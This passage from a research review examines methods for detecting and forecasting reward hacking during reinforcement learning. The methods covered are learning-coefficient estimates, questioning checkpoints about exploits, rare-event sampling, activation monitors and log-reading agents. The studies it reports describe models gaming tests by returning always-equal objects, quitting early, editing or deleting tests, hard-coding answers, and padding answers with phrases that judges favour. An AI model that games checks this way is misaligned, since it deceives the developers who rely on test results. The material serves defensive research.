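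In a simpler variant, phase 2a, the policy ignores the cheese completely. To identify the phases automatically, the researchers measured how far the policy's action probabilities were from each phase's pattern across every position. They assigned a phase when the distance was below 15% of its maximum. The timing of phase 3 changes little for cutoffs between 8% and 16%, but above 16% the method detects phase 2b too early. The method also requires a description of each phase in advance, which nobody would have for an undiscovered exploit.

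The estimates in the table come from 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. Elliott and colleagues chose these settings because most runs with them showed both transitions. They sampled six checkpoints in each phase. At each transition, the regret dropped sharply and the estimate of λ rose sharply, as the theory predicts.

The estimate then fell gradually during phase 3 in every run, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think that training was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. The overall size of the parameters can't explain the fall, because it increased throughout training. The estimate could help with monitoring because it reflects something inside the network that behaviour doesn't reveal, but it can also change a lot when nothing of practical importance is happening.

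### How much of the rise is complexity?

These estimates are hard to interpret as volumes near a minimum. The researchers set nβ to 1,000, so an estimate of 329 means that the sampled policies earned on average 0.33 less reward than the checkpoint, out of a maximum of 1. By a rough calculation, phase 3 policies earn about 0.37 more than phase 2b policies, because they reach the cheese in the 42% of episodes where phase 2b policies miss it. The policies sampled around a phase 3 checkpoint were therefore nearly as bad, on average, as those of the previous phase.

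This also means that a better policy has more reward to lose. In supervised learning the loss can rise without limit, but a policy can't lose more reward than it has. Part of the staircase could therefore come from how much reward the policy has to lose rather than from its complexity. Elliott and colleagues tested whether the estimate is a linear function of the regret and rejected this with a p-value of about 0.0001, but the relationship could still be curved.

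Another of their experiments is better evidence that the estimate adds information. They repeated the sampling with the cheese always in the corner, where phases 2b and 3 are both optimal and so have the same regret. The transition between them still often appeared as a spike or a change of slope in the estimate, although the estimates were much noisier within and between runs.

The theory predicts timing less well. The estimates of λ for phases 2b and 3 differ by about 200, and the rewards differ by about 0.37, so the formula predicts a switch at about 4,600 episodes, less than half of the 9,600 used in a single training update. In the paper's main example, the policy was still in phase 2b after about 2,000 updates, or 19 million episodes. Elliott and colleagues don't claim that the formula gives the timing of gradient training, and this calculation suggests against using it that way.

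Even the direction isn't always right. Elliott and colleagues say that a larger α increases the incentive to leave phase 1. According to the theory, this should bring the switch forward. But in the formula they fitted to their runs, the step at which phase 2b begins is

−180 + 688α + 15h, with h = 1 / (1 − γ),

so a larger α delays it.

That formula is also a useful baseline. It was within 9.1% of the actual step in every run, although the researchers fitted it to the same runs. Someone who knew only the settings could have predicted this transition well without estimating λ.

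### Whether the estimate moves first

To give a warning, the estimate would have to change while the behaviour still looked normal, but in phase 1 it stayed at about 28 until the policy left that phase. The published curves show the estimate and the regret changing together, and Elliott and colleagues report no lead time.

The theory doesn't predict one either, because λ in the free energy formula is a fixed property of each solution. In the example with losses of 0.10 and 0.05, the simple solution's λ stays at 5 as n grows from 1,000 to 2,299. To forecast the switch, a developer would need the loss and λ of the next solution, which usually aren't available until the policy has found it.

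A developer who knows of an exploit could fine-tune a copy of the policy to use it and estimate λ for both versions. But this would be a poor way to predict when the policy will switch to the exploit, because the switching formula was wrong by a factor of thousands in the gridworld.

Estimating the coefficient separately for different parts of the network is more promising. Elliott and colleagues cite supervised work that varied only some of a transformer's parameters and saw its attention heads, which draw information from earlier words, take on different roles. They suggest doing the same for the layers of a policy, which might reveal internal changes before they are visible in behaviour. In Howe's experiments on language models, an internal component formed well before the ability that depended on it, which gives some reason for optimism. Nobody seems to have tried this on a policy that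 later exploited its reward, and it would multiply the compute needed by the number of parts.

### What would happen with a flawed reward

The gridworld reward matches what the designer wants, and both transitions improved the policy. If anything, the problem was the second-to-last stage. Elliott and colleagues note that stopping the main run early would leave the designer with a mouse that runs to the corner when it should look for cheese.

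They argue that the theory also applies to reward hacking. A reward model may learn to reward length because that rule is simpler than judging real quality and fits the human comparisons nearly as well. This is plausible, but they did not test it. It also explains only how the proxy becomes flawed, not when a policy will begin to exploit it.

The estimate can't show whether a new stage is harmful. The sampler uses only the policy and the training reward, so the limit that Moya and colleagues proved for alarms restricted to those inputs applies here.

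Even the direction of the change is uncertain. It depends on how the exploit compares with the honest policy:

| The exploit is | Bayesian prediction | Change in λ at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Better rewarded and more complex | Takes over once n is large enough | Rises, as it would for a useful skill |
| Better rewarded and simpler | Dominates from the start | Falls, if training finds the exploit late |
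| Equally rewarded and simpler | Gains weight steadily as n grows | Falls while the reward stays flat |

The missing run_tests() in the SimHack experiments might belong in the second row. One function that passes everything works on every problem, which seems simpler than learning to program. Bayesian learning would use it immediately, so a late switch would be due to the time gradient training takes to find and reinforce it. The reward would then rise while the estimate fell, whereas in the gridworld every large gain in reward came with a higher estimate. A developer could take a rising reward with a falling estimate as a reason to read some rollouts.

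However, the estimate might instead rise when exploitation begins. Deng and colleagues, in their workshop paper on the direction of parameter updates, cite recent work that links reward hacking to sharp minima, where small changes to the parameters quickly increase the loss. Sharper directions contribute more to the estimate. No one has yet measured which effect is stronger.

### Work on language models

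Elliott and colleagues leave language models to future work, some of which may have started. Several of them belong to Timaeus, a non-profit research group whose Hugging Face page lists a one-billion-parameter language model. The model's name indicates that it was trained with reinforcement learning on the sentiment of its text, but the page gives no results.

The closest finished work is *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). They sampled parameters around a 9-billion-parameter reward model, so the sampling is possible at that size, though they did not estimate λ. For each pair of responses in the training data, they checked whether the loss on that pair rose and fell together with the loss on parts of a benchmark. This told them which pairs made the model favour long or heavily formatted answers. They then retrained the model with less weight on those pairs and more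 on others.

Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the worse answer had the more impressive style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when the better answer did. It fell slightly, from 70.6% to 69.1%, when the answers matched in style. So the new model relied less on style but was no better at judging content. This could still help prevent exploitation, since a policy would gain less from padding its answers, but it isn't a way to detect exploitation during a run.

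The compute required is a serious obstacle to monitoring a language model this way. For each gridworld checkpoint, Elliott and colleagues ran five chains of 6,000 sampling steps, which took five GPU-hours, compared with about three for a whole training run. If each step needed 256 new rollouts, as in the default SimHack setup, a single checkpoint would require 7.7 million rollouts, or 40% of the number in all 325 SimHack runs combined. Shorter chains or reused rollouts would reduce this, but Elliott and colleagues already used more chains than is usual in supervised learning because their estimates were noisier.

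The gridworld is a better place for a first test. Researchers could add a square that rewards the mouse without cheese, and compare runs that have this loophole with runs that don't. They could calculate the true reward exactly and look for a difference in the estimated local learning coefficients before the mouse starts visiting the square. Ten runs of each kind, with 18 checkpoints per run, would take about 1,800 GPU-hours of sampling, somewhat less than the original 25 runs needed.

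## Test checkpoints for exploits they rarely show

Measuring the local learning coefficient requires no examples of exploits, but a developer who has some can use them to test a saved checkpoint long before the policy produces such exploits often. In one test, the developer shows the model an exploit and asks it questions about the exploit. In another, the developer steers the model towards exploiting and calculates how often it would exploit without the steering. Both tests are meant to measure something that grows while the exploit is still too rare to count.

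Prime Intellect concluded from its experiments with secretly rewarded words that no starting frequency is low enough to be safe, so even rare exploits are worth testing for.

Each test has one main study behind it, and both studies found signals that rise before exploitation becomes common. But there is little evidence that these signals can distinguish runs that will switch to exploitation from runs that won't.

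### Asking the model about exploits

Beigi and colleagues test for an ability they call PRIME (short for their paper's title and unrelated to Prime Intellect). They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems using incomplete tests with three known loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, quit before the tests finished, or add a configuration file that changed how the tests ran. The pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests collapsed after about step 100. They counted a program as an exploit if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

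PRIME has three components: judging whether a program is correct, predicting whether an incomplete set of tests would accept it, and explaining how a wrong program could pass. Beigi and colleagues looked for them in the model's written reasoning during training, in its answers to direct questions, and in its activations.

The warning score discussed earlier under onset rules comes from the direct questions. At every checkpoint, the model receives the same tasks and finished programs, with one question for each component and no test results. Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade each answer from 0 to 5. The score is the share of the fixed exploits for which all three answers get at least 4. In audited cases, the two judges agreed 94% of the time on whether an answer reached 4, and people agreed with them 92% of the time.

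The direct questions brought out more than the written reasoning did. About a third of the loophole explanations they elicited did not appear in the reasoning. But the questions also help the model. The third asks whether some mechanism could let the program pass a proxy evaluator despite failing the task, so it measures whether the model can explain a loophole when prompted, which is easier than finding one. The wording never changes, so a rise in the score still reflects a change in the model.

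The signals appeared in this order:

| Signal | Step |
|---|---|
| Judging correctness passes 0.25 | 27 |
| Predicting the tests passes 0.25 | 47 |
| Explaining the loophole passes 0.25 | 103 |
| All three together pass 0.35 | 124 |
| At least 25% of rollouts exploit, at two evaluations running | 164 |

On this reading, the first component gives more than 130 steps of warning. But a judge gives 4 for a "clear assessment of whether the solution satisfies the task" and must ignore test results, so a model that confidently calls an exploit correct can get a high mark.

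This seems to have happened. At step 40, after the first component had passed its threshold, 82% of the model's reasoning about the fixed exploits presented them as correct solutions, and only 11% acknowledged that they were wrong. By step 200, 14% presented them as correct and 74% acknowledged that they were wrong. The early rise probably came from the model learning to give definite answers about code, which is not a warning sign. The joint score is less affected, because the model can hardly explain how a wrong program passes while calling it correct. The first signal specific to exploitation therefore came at step 103, after performance on the complete tests had peaked.

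### Does the score add to a count of exploits?

A developer can already count exploits, so the score is only useful if it predicts something the count doesn't. Beigi and colleagues grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset by their score and their current exploit rate, then looked up the exploit rate 20 steps later:

| PRIME score | Exploit rate now below 5% | Middle group | Exploit rate now 15–30% |
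|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Medium | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

The first column is the most interesting for early warning. Within 20 steps, checkpoints that rarely exploited but had a high score were exploiting in an average of 37% of rollouts, compared with 25% for checkpoints that had already exploited in 15 to 30% of rollouts but had a low score.

Some of the difference in the first column could arise because the "below 5%" group is wide, including rates of both 0.1% and 4.9%. If the odds of exploiting grow tenfold every 25 steps, as in the earlier example, these rates become 0.6% and 24% after 20 steps. The score may partly separate checkpoints by how far the exploit has already spread, which a more precise count would also do.

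This explanation works less well for the last column. If they grew at the same speed, starting rates of 15% and 30% would reach 53% and 73%, a much narrower range than the observed 25% to 63%. So the score probably carries extra information, though some of it may still come from the training step. A fairer test would compare the score with a forecast based on the step, the exact exploit rate and the recent growth in that rate.

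Beigi and colleagues don't report how many runs the 200 checkpoints come from. If they saved a checkpoint every five steps, 200 checkpoints from before step 164 would come from about six runs.

### What a high score means when the loophole is closed

A good code reviewer could get full marks on all three questions without ever exploiting a test, so ordinary training in programming might also raise the score. The obvious control is a run with no loophole from the start. Beigi and colleagues describe hardened tests and random rewards as part of their design, but the results they report come from copies of one checkpoint, at step 180, when the score was already 0.74 and 40% of rollouts were exploits. They can't give a false-positive rate for an alarm in a fresh run.

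They do show that the score can stay high without any exploitation. When the researchers closed all three loopholes, the score was still 0.73 at the end of the test. When they trained on the complete tests instead, exploits fell from 40% of rollouts to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the score still ended at 0.71. An alarm set at 0.35 would have stayed on throughout.

Beigi and colleagues argue that such an alarm would be justified because the model remained ready to exploit. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps on the complete ones, the exploit rate reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. This matters to anyone who repairs a reward and continues from the same checkpoint. It is weaker evidence for the score, because 3% of rollouts were still exploits when the flawed tests returned. If the odds grew tenfold every 21 steps, the rate would rise from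 3% to 25% in about 22 steps, so a simple count of exploits would also have been enough to predict a fast rebound.

With random rewards, the score fell to about 0.15, the level of an honest model. Random rewards might also have made the model worse at explaining code in general, which would lower the score too.

The score was better at following a switch between exploits. In three further copies, the researchers closed two of the loopholes and left the third open. After 60 steps, exploits of the open loophole made up 85 to 91% of all exploits. The model got better at explaining that loophole 12 to 17 steps before it began exploiting it more often. A developer who closes one loophole could use such questions to check which known exploit the policy is moving towards.

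For other models, Beigi and colleagues report only the end of training:

| Model | PRIME score | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.10 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.78 | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.82 | 48% |

Models with very low scores exploited little, but the model with the highest score did not have the highest exploit rate. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety training partly suppressed exploitation in the Llama model. A threshold chosen on one model may therefore not suit another, and these figures don't show whether the 40-step lead carries over.

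### Estimating the rate of a rare exploit

The second approach tries to measure the exploit rate itself when it is too low for ordinary sampling. EleutherAI used importance sampling, which draws samples from a distribution where the exploit is common and then corrects for the difference.

The researchers wanted openings of reasoning that lead to exploits but that the model might plausibly write itself. They call their way of producing them reasoning interpolation. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits with the reasoning left out, which gave them a "donor". The donor then solved problems with reasoning, and about 34% of its responses were successful exploits. They took the first few words of the donor's reasoning and let the original model continue from there. With p(y) for the probability that the original model writes opening y, and q(y) for the donor's probability, the estimated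 exploit rate from m samples is

(1/m) Σ Eᵢ · p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ),

where Eᵢ is 1 if the continuation is an exploit and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the donor uses a certain opening 20% of the time and the original model uses it 0.01% of the time. After this opening, the original model exploits in 10% of cases. Its exploit rate by this route is therefore 0.001%, so ordinary sampling would find about one exploit per 100,000 rollouts. When the original model continues from the donor's openings, about one rollout in 50 is an exploit, and each is weighted by 0.01 / 20, or 0.0005. This gives the same 0.001% estimate from far fewer rollouts.

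The method goes wrong when the original model sometimes exploits in a way that the donor hardly ever does. Suppose the original model starts 5% of its responses with an ordinary opening and also exploits in 1% of those, while the donor uses that opening once in a million responses. These exploits add 0.05% to the true rate, but 1,000 samples from the donor will almost certainly miss them, and the estimate will be about 50 times too low. If one did appear in the sample, it would count as 50,000 exploits and push the estimated rate to 5,000%.

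EleutherAI's results show both kinds of error. The model was GPT-OSS-20b, which the researchers fine-tuned on 14 types of exploit and tested on others. For the true rate, they sampled up to 64 ordinary responses to each problem:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% | 100,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% | 60 times too low |
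| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 140% | 35% | 4 times too high |
| 228 | 110% | 61% | 1.8 times too high |

EleutherAI describes the early estimates as two to five orders of magnitude too low. The ratios in the last column are calculated from the published rates, because EleutherAI's printed ratios for checkpoints 6 and 25 are a tenth of what those rates imply.

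A low estimate is therefore no evidence that a run is safe. The estimates become roughly right only when ordinary sampling would find the exploit anyway. They are also erratic, because the early figures rest on only one to ten successful exploits. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose by 50%.

The donor's openings were still much better than the alternatives. At the first checkpoint, the original model exploited after 4.1% of the donor's five-word openings. Openings from a donor of another model family led to exploits 3.8% of the time, but the original model was typically about three trillion times less likely to produce them. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 led to exploits only 0.5% of the time.

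### Early exploits can look like accidents

The estimates were too low partly because the openings contained the wrong kind of reasoning. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind ordinary exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass":

| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | With no such word | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 99% of the way through |
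| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41% |

Early on, most exploits followed reasoning that looked innocent. The donor's openings tended to mention the exploit within the first few words, so they missed exploits of this kind. A word search is a crude way to judge reasoning, and training on examples of exploits may itself produce exploits without matching reasoning. But Beigi and colleagues saw something similar in reinforcement learning. In their example, at step 40 the model returned an object that equals everything and described it as a valid solution. The model didn't acknowledge in its reasoning until step 140 that the program failed to solve the problem but would pass the tests.

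Any test for deliberate exploitation is limited because reinforcement learning rewards a passing program whether or not the model's reasoning mentions a loophole. An exploit can therefore start to spread as a lucky mistake, and the model may only later become able to explain it.

The most common early exploit may not be the one that takes over. When Deng and colleagues let models pass by satisfying only the visible examples, many of the programs that passed this way at first were simply incorrect attempts. Clear hard-coding was much rarer, but it eventually dominated. Their simulator also ranks problems by its estimate of how strongly an exploit on one encourages exploits on others. One response to the top-ranked problem returned the exact answers to three example inputs and 0 for everything else. A developer with complete earlier runs could use this ranking to decide which problems to test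 most heavily at each checkpoint. Deng and colleagues don't report whether the ranking would have predicted the onset of exploitation earlier.

### Predicting exploits from the trend

The estimates were far too low, but EleutherAI found their trend informative. For each type of exploit, the researchers fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%.

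| Source of the prediction | AUROC, two checkpoints | AUROC, three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Donor from the same model | 90% | 100% |
| Donor from another model family | 63% | 82% |
| Openings written by Claude | 27% | 52% |
| Probability of example exploits | 50% | 45% |

The test had only 16 cases. Eight were exploit types in the model trained on exploits, and six of those passed 10% while two stayed below it. The other eight cases were controls, in which a model had trained on unrelated data and never learned to exploit.

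Ranking the models only by whether they had trained on exploits would give an AUROC of 90%. This ranking puts the six positive cases above the eight controls, which orders 48 of the 60 pairs correctly, and ties the remaining 12, which count half. The result after two checkpoints is therefore no better than this ranking. The perfect result after three checkpoints improves on it only by placing the six exploits that became common above the two that didn't, which a random order of those eight would do one time in 28.

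EleutherAI acknowledges this problem and says that two such cases are too few for a confident conclusion. The weaker methods did not reliably separate the two models, so the comparison is good evidence that a related donor produces better openings, but not that the method can forecast a switch.

Another limitation is that the study used supervised fine-tuning. The researchers chose it because it was cheaper, had a more predictable learning curve and avoided software problems. In EleutherAI's earlier experiments, they had also found it harder than expected to get models to exploit through reinforcement learning. But a model that trains on exploits from the first step will almost inevitably become more likely to exploit, whereas in reinforcement learning the exploit first has to appear in a rollout and earn a reward. The study's prompts also contained hints explaining how to carry out the exploit.

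A better test would use repeated reinforcement learning runs. Even then, the developer would need examples of the exploit to train the donor, so the method can't be expected to catch an exploit nobody has thought of.

Other sampling methods might give better estimates. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses gradients to find inputs that lead to a rare output. However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which credits this work to Wu and Hilton, deals with single output tokens, and an exploit is a whole program. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shifts a model's activations to make harmful responses more common. Its method can generate the first part of a response with the shifted model and the rest with the original, which keeps the correction for the shift manageable.

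In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without a donor. They pause regularly to give more of the sampling budget to the partial responses that look most likely to end in the rare event. This could suit accidental exploits better, because the openings come from the model itself. It still depends on recognising promising partial responses, which Liu and colleagues do using the model's activations.

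### Reading activations

A monitor can read activations without waiting for the model to answer a question or finish a program. For each PRIME component, Beigi and colleagues recorded the activations h at the end of the question. They averaged the activations for questions whose answers scored 4 or 5, and subtracted the average for those that scored 0 or 1. With v for the resulting direction, the activation score is

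s = (v · h) / ‖v‖.

On held-out examples, these scores separated high marks from low ones with an AUROC of 85 to 90%. Removing all three directions from the model's activations lowered the exploit rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed its coding accuracy when no tests were involved. The directions are therefore involved in exploitation, though removing them also increased ordinary failures.

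The three activation scores add little early warning. They rose at steps 22, 43 and 96, only four to seven steps before the corresponding answers did, and their directions came from a later checkpoint.

Wu and Tang avoided this problem by taking their "shortcut" direction from the model before reinforcement learning. The same direction extracted after training was almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, so a monitor could use the original direction throughout training. They also ran the control missing from the PRIME study. In runs where the model couldn't edit its tests, the average score stayed flat. This makes the direction a more credible detector, but still not an early warning.

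Other activation monitors flag an exploit before the model has finished writing it. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) describes a monitor that gives a score at every token. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then trained classifiers to tell their activations apart. The signal was strongest early in the reasoning for Llama and late for Qwen. A signal in the first 64 tokens may come early enough to stop the exploit in that response, but the policy could already have been exploiting for hundreds of training steps.

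The researchers also ran a test that is closer to monitoring a training run. They fine-tuned copies of the model on mixtures with 5, 10, 50 or 90% reward-hacking examples, and the classifiers' average score generally rose with the share of those examples. Classifiers trained on the two extremes could therefore detect intermediate cases. But these were separate finished models, not checkpoints of one run. The classifiers also learned which copy had written a response, not whether that response contained an exploit, so they could have picked up any other difference between the two sets of training data.

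In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead labelled the behaviour in 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems. Their monitor combines activations with simple features of the finished files. It separated shortcuts from honest work on the same problem with an AUROC of 99.7%, and added 8 milliseconds per response. They also tested it on partly written responses, but point out that this does not measure how early the warning comes before a shortcut.

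Their most useful finding for early warning is that monitors detect attempted exploits much better when their training labels also count failed attempts. Under labels based on success, an attempt counts as harmless if the model deletes one test but still fails another. On problems with editable tests, monitors trained on such labels ranked attempted shortcuts with an AUROC of 13 to 65%, compared with 96% or more for monitors trained on attempts.

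Attempts can come well before success. In Wu and Tang's runs, the first attempts to rewrite tests mostly failed. An alarm for attempts would have gone off at the start, but it would not have shown which runs would later switch to rewriting tests. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Llama still returned to rewriting the tests, but the other model, Phi-4-mini, kept solving the problems legitimately.

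## Read rollouts and training logs with language models

A language model can read what the policy writes and report anything suspicious, including shortcuts that nobody has listed, whereas most tests of a saved checkpoint require examples of the exploit. It can judge rollouts one at a time, or compare early responses with later ones and look for behaviors that have become more common.

Wang and colleagues, in the main study of both approaches, found that comparing worked better. Their best detector located the onset of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. But it read finished logs, so this result doesn't show that a language model can warn of exploitation during training.

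### Judging one rollout at a time

A single-rollout monitor reads a whole transcript, including any written reasoning and commands, and gives it a suspicion score. The developer picks a threshold that few honest rollouts exceed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) set its thresholds so that each monitor flagged 2% of successful coding transcripts from models that had not yet trained on exploits. One of its two benchmarks had only 187 such transcripts, so the threshold there depends on about four of them, and the real false-positive rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 5%.

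Even a true false-positive rate of 2% can hide an early exploit. In a batch of 256 rollouts, the monitor flags about 5 honest ones, give or take 2. An exploit that has reached 1% of rollouts adds two or three flags at most, which a developer couldn't distinguish from chance. Pooling ten batches gives about 51 false flags, give or take 7, and up to 26 correct ones, which is enough to notice.

This only works if the false-positive rate stays the same during training, and it may not. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, the monitors caught a larger share of some models' exploits than of others' on one benchmark, but the difference mostly disappeared on the 70 tasks that every model exploited. The number of alarms can therefore change just because a run has moved to different problems. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also reports that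 a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it works during training.

Some exploits look harmless in any single rollout. A medical answer that ends with "feel free to ask" isn't suspicious on its own, but it becomes so when most answers end that way and few did 50 steps earlier.

### A testbed with planted shortcuts

Wang and colleagues built their testbed, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), to produce exploits of this kind with a known cause. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on two sets of prompts: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench, which contains medical questions. One language-model judge scored each response against a list of criteria. A second judge checked only for the planted shortcut. The policy earned

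proxy reward = clean score + 0.5b,

where b is 1 if the second judge found the shortcut and 0 otherwise. There were four shortcuts: favoured words, a rigid three-part format, a friendly tone and self-praise. Each run had one of them, which made eight runs in total, and six led to exploitation.

Mahmoud and colleagues studied how policies exploit judges without planting any shortcuts. This approach is more realistic, but there is more room to dispute which shortcut a policy is using and when it started.

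CHERRL computes its reference onset with the joint rule described earlier. It combines three thresholds for the reward gap with four thresholds, from 15 to 30%, for the share of high-scoring responses that use the shortcut. Each of the twelve combinations gives an onset step. The most common step is the reference, and the earliest and latest give a range. Even the lowest gap threshold requires about 16% of all responses to use the shortcut, so an alarm at the reference onset is late for a developer who wants to act at 1%.

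To check whether people could recognise the shortcuts, five of the paper's authors labelled 120 responses from four runs without knowing the training steps. All five gave the same label to 85 responses, and at least three agreed on every response. The shortcuts are therefore easy to recognise consistently. Their agreement doesn't confirm the reference onsets, because the paper doesn't report how the labels changed around each onset.

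The exploits hurt performance. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, a model trained without a planted shortcut scored 47.4, and the model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1.

The shortcuts spread at very different speeds. In the HealthBench run that rewarded phrases such as "feel free", the shortcut rose from 20% prevalence at step 93 to 60% at step 111. The three-part format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. Even when asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced this format in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other shortcuts.

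### How the detection agent searches

The Reward Hacking Detection Agent is a language model with tools for reading and analysing a log. It has access to the training step, prompt, response, proxy reward and judging criteria for each rollout, but not to the clean score, the bonus or the reference onset. Its tools let it read samples from any step, check for common kinds of shortcut, run its own Python code and keep track of hypotheses.

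In successful searches, the agent first samples responses from across the run. When late responses share a feature that early ones lack, it treats that feature as a possible shortcut and counts how often it appears at several steps. It then reads more responses from the period when the count rises, and reports an onset with its evidence. In one search of the "feel free" run, the agent noticed the closing phrase, narrowed down when it spread, and chose step 91, the reference onset.

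The search can also find the exploit but misjudge when it began. During development, a version that used a different language model compared little more than the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct run with favoured words. It placed the onset at step 631, the end of the run, instead of step 116. The final agent made similar mistakes in several runs when the researchers allowed it only a few tool calls.

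### How close the detectors came

Wang and colleagues compared their agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, and with monitors that judged the policy's written reasoning and answers at separate steps. The following table shows the best version of their agent and the better of the two reasoning monitors:

| Task and shortcut | Reference onset | Range | Detection agent | Reasoning monitor |
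|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, favoured words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 | No alarm |
| HealthBench, favoured words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 | No alarm |
| HealthBench, friendly tone | 68 | 68–79 | 75 | No alarm |

Adding up the errors over all six runs gives the overall comparison. The last column counts only the steps by which an estimate fell outside the range:

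| Detector | Runs with an alarm | Total error | Error outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 steps | 11 steps |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 6 of 6 | 167 steps | 20 steps |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 198 steps | 80 steps |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet | 6 of 6 | 269 steps | 86 steps |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 274 steps | 224 steps |
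| Claude Code, Claude Haiku | 6 of 6 | 420 steps | 329 steps |
| Reasoning monitor | 3 of 6 | 217 steps | 172 steps |
| Reasoning monitor that also sees the reward | 3 of 6 | 300 steps | 255 steps |

The best agent's errors total 120 steps, but 82 of those come from the run with the three-part format, where its estimate is still within the range. In the other five runs, it was off by fewer than 8 steps on average.

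It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from the agent's design. Claude Code with the same model, Qwen3.5-plus, had a total error 78 steps larger than the detection agent's. This difference is more than accounted for by the VerInstruct run with favoured words, where Claude Code was off by 104 steps and the detection agent by 16. Claude Code was closer on the three-part format. The comparison also isn't a fully independent test, because the developers had already tried an earlier version of their agent on at least one of the six runs.

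The reasoning monitors had a much harder task than the detection agent, which processed about 17 times as much text per run. They saw only three responses from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, about 42 steps apart in a run of 631, and couldn't choose where to look next. Even at a step where 20% of responses used the shortcut, three random responses would all lack it about half the time. The monitors' failures therefore show that sparse, isolated checks work badly, but not how well a monitor would do if it read every rollout.

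In the VerInstruct run with self-praise, the reasoning monitor's average alarm came 146 steps before the reference onset. This could easily be a false alarm that happened to come early, because the monitor's estimates typically varied by about 160 steps when the researchers repeated the test on four runs, compared with 8 for the detection agent.

### Finished logs and live runs

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* distinguishes monitoring during training from audits after it. Wang and colleagues' test counts as an audit. They say the detectors ran "alongside training", but also describe their agent's default setting as "offline retrospective detection". They report no test in which a detector received a log that ended before the exploitation began.

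A complete log makes the task much easier. By the end of a run, the shortcut may appear in most responses, so the agent can identify it there and work backwards. It can also check that the shortcut persisted after the suspected onset. If the log ended at step 60 of the "feel free" run, the agent would have to pick out the phrase while it was still uncommon, among many other changes training had made to the answers.

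For the same reason, an estimate slightly before the reference onset doesn't count as a warning. The agent placed the onset of that run at step 86, five steps before the reference onset at step 91, but it used responses from long after step 91.

Researchers could test whether the agent gives early warning by giving it the log up to step 20, then up to step 40, and so on, and recording when it first raises an alarm. Reading one log cost about 5 cents at the prices Wang and colleagues paid, so 24 readings of the slowest run would cost just over a dollar. Reading every 20 steps might still be too slow for some exploits. In the "feel free" run, the onset falls between the readings at steps 80 and 100. Unless the agent flagged the phrase at step 80, its alarm would come at step 100 at the earliest, nine steps after the onset and 11 steps before the shortcut reached 60%.

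### Runs without exploitation

All six runs in the comparison contained an exploit, so a detector that raised an alarm on every log would have had no misses. The two runs without exploitation rewarded a friendly tone on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench, and the proxy reward and clean score stayed close together in both. Wang and colleagues could have used these two logs to measure how often the detectors raise false alarms, but they didn't give them to any detector, so the study has no false-alarm rate.

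Two runs would have been too few anyway, because a detector that raised no alarm in either could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The researchers also trained a model on each set of prompts without a planted shortcut. Including those two runs would bring the total to four and lower the upper limit to 53%. But an alarm in those two runs wouldn't necessarily be false, because a policy can also exploit a judge's natural biases.

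There are signs that false alarms would be a problem. Claude Code with Claude Haiku placed the onset 302 steps early in the HealthBench run with self-praise, because it mistook growing response length for the exploit. With Claude Opus, it made a similar mistake about formatting and placed the onset of the three-part format 180 steps early. Answers often become longer and more heavily formatted in ordinary training, so the same mistake could trigger an alarm in a healthy run.

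The detection agent also sometimes misidentified the exploit. In the HealthBench run with self-praise, one version placed the onset within one step of the reference but described the exploit as a formatting template. A developer who trusted that description might fix the wrong part of the reward.

### A signal from the first 60 steps

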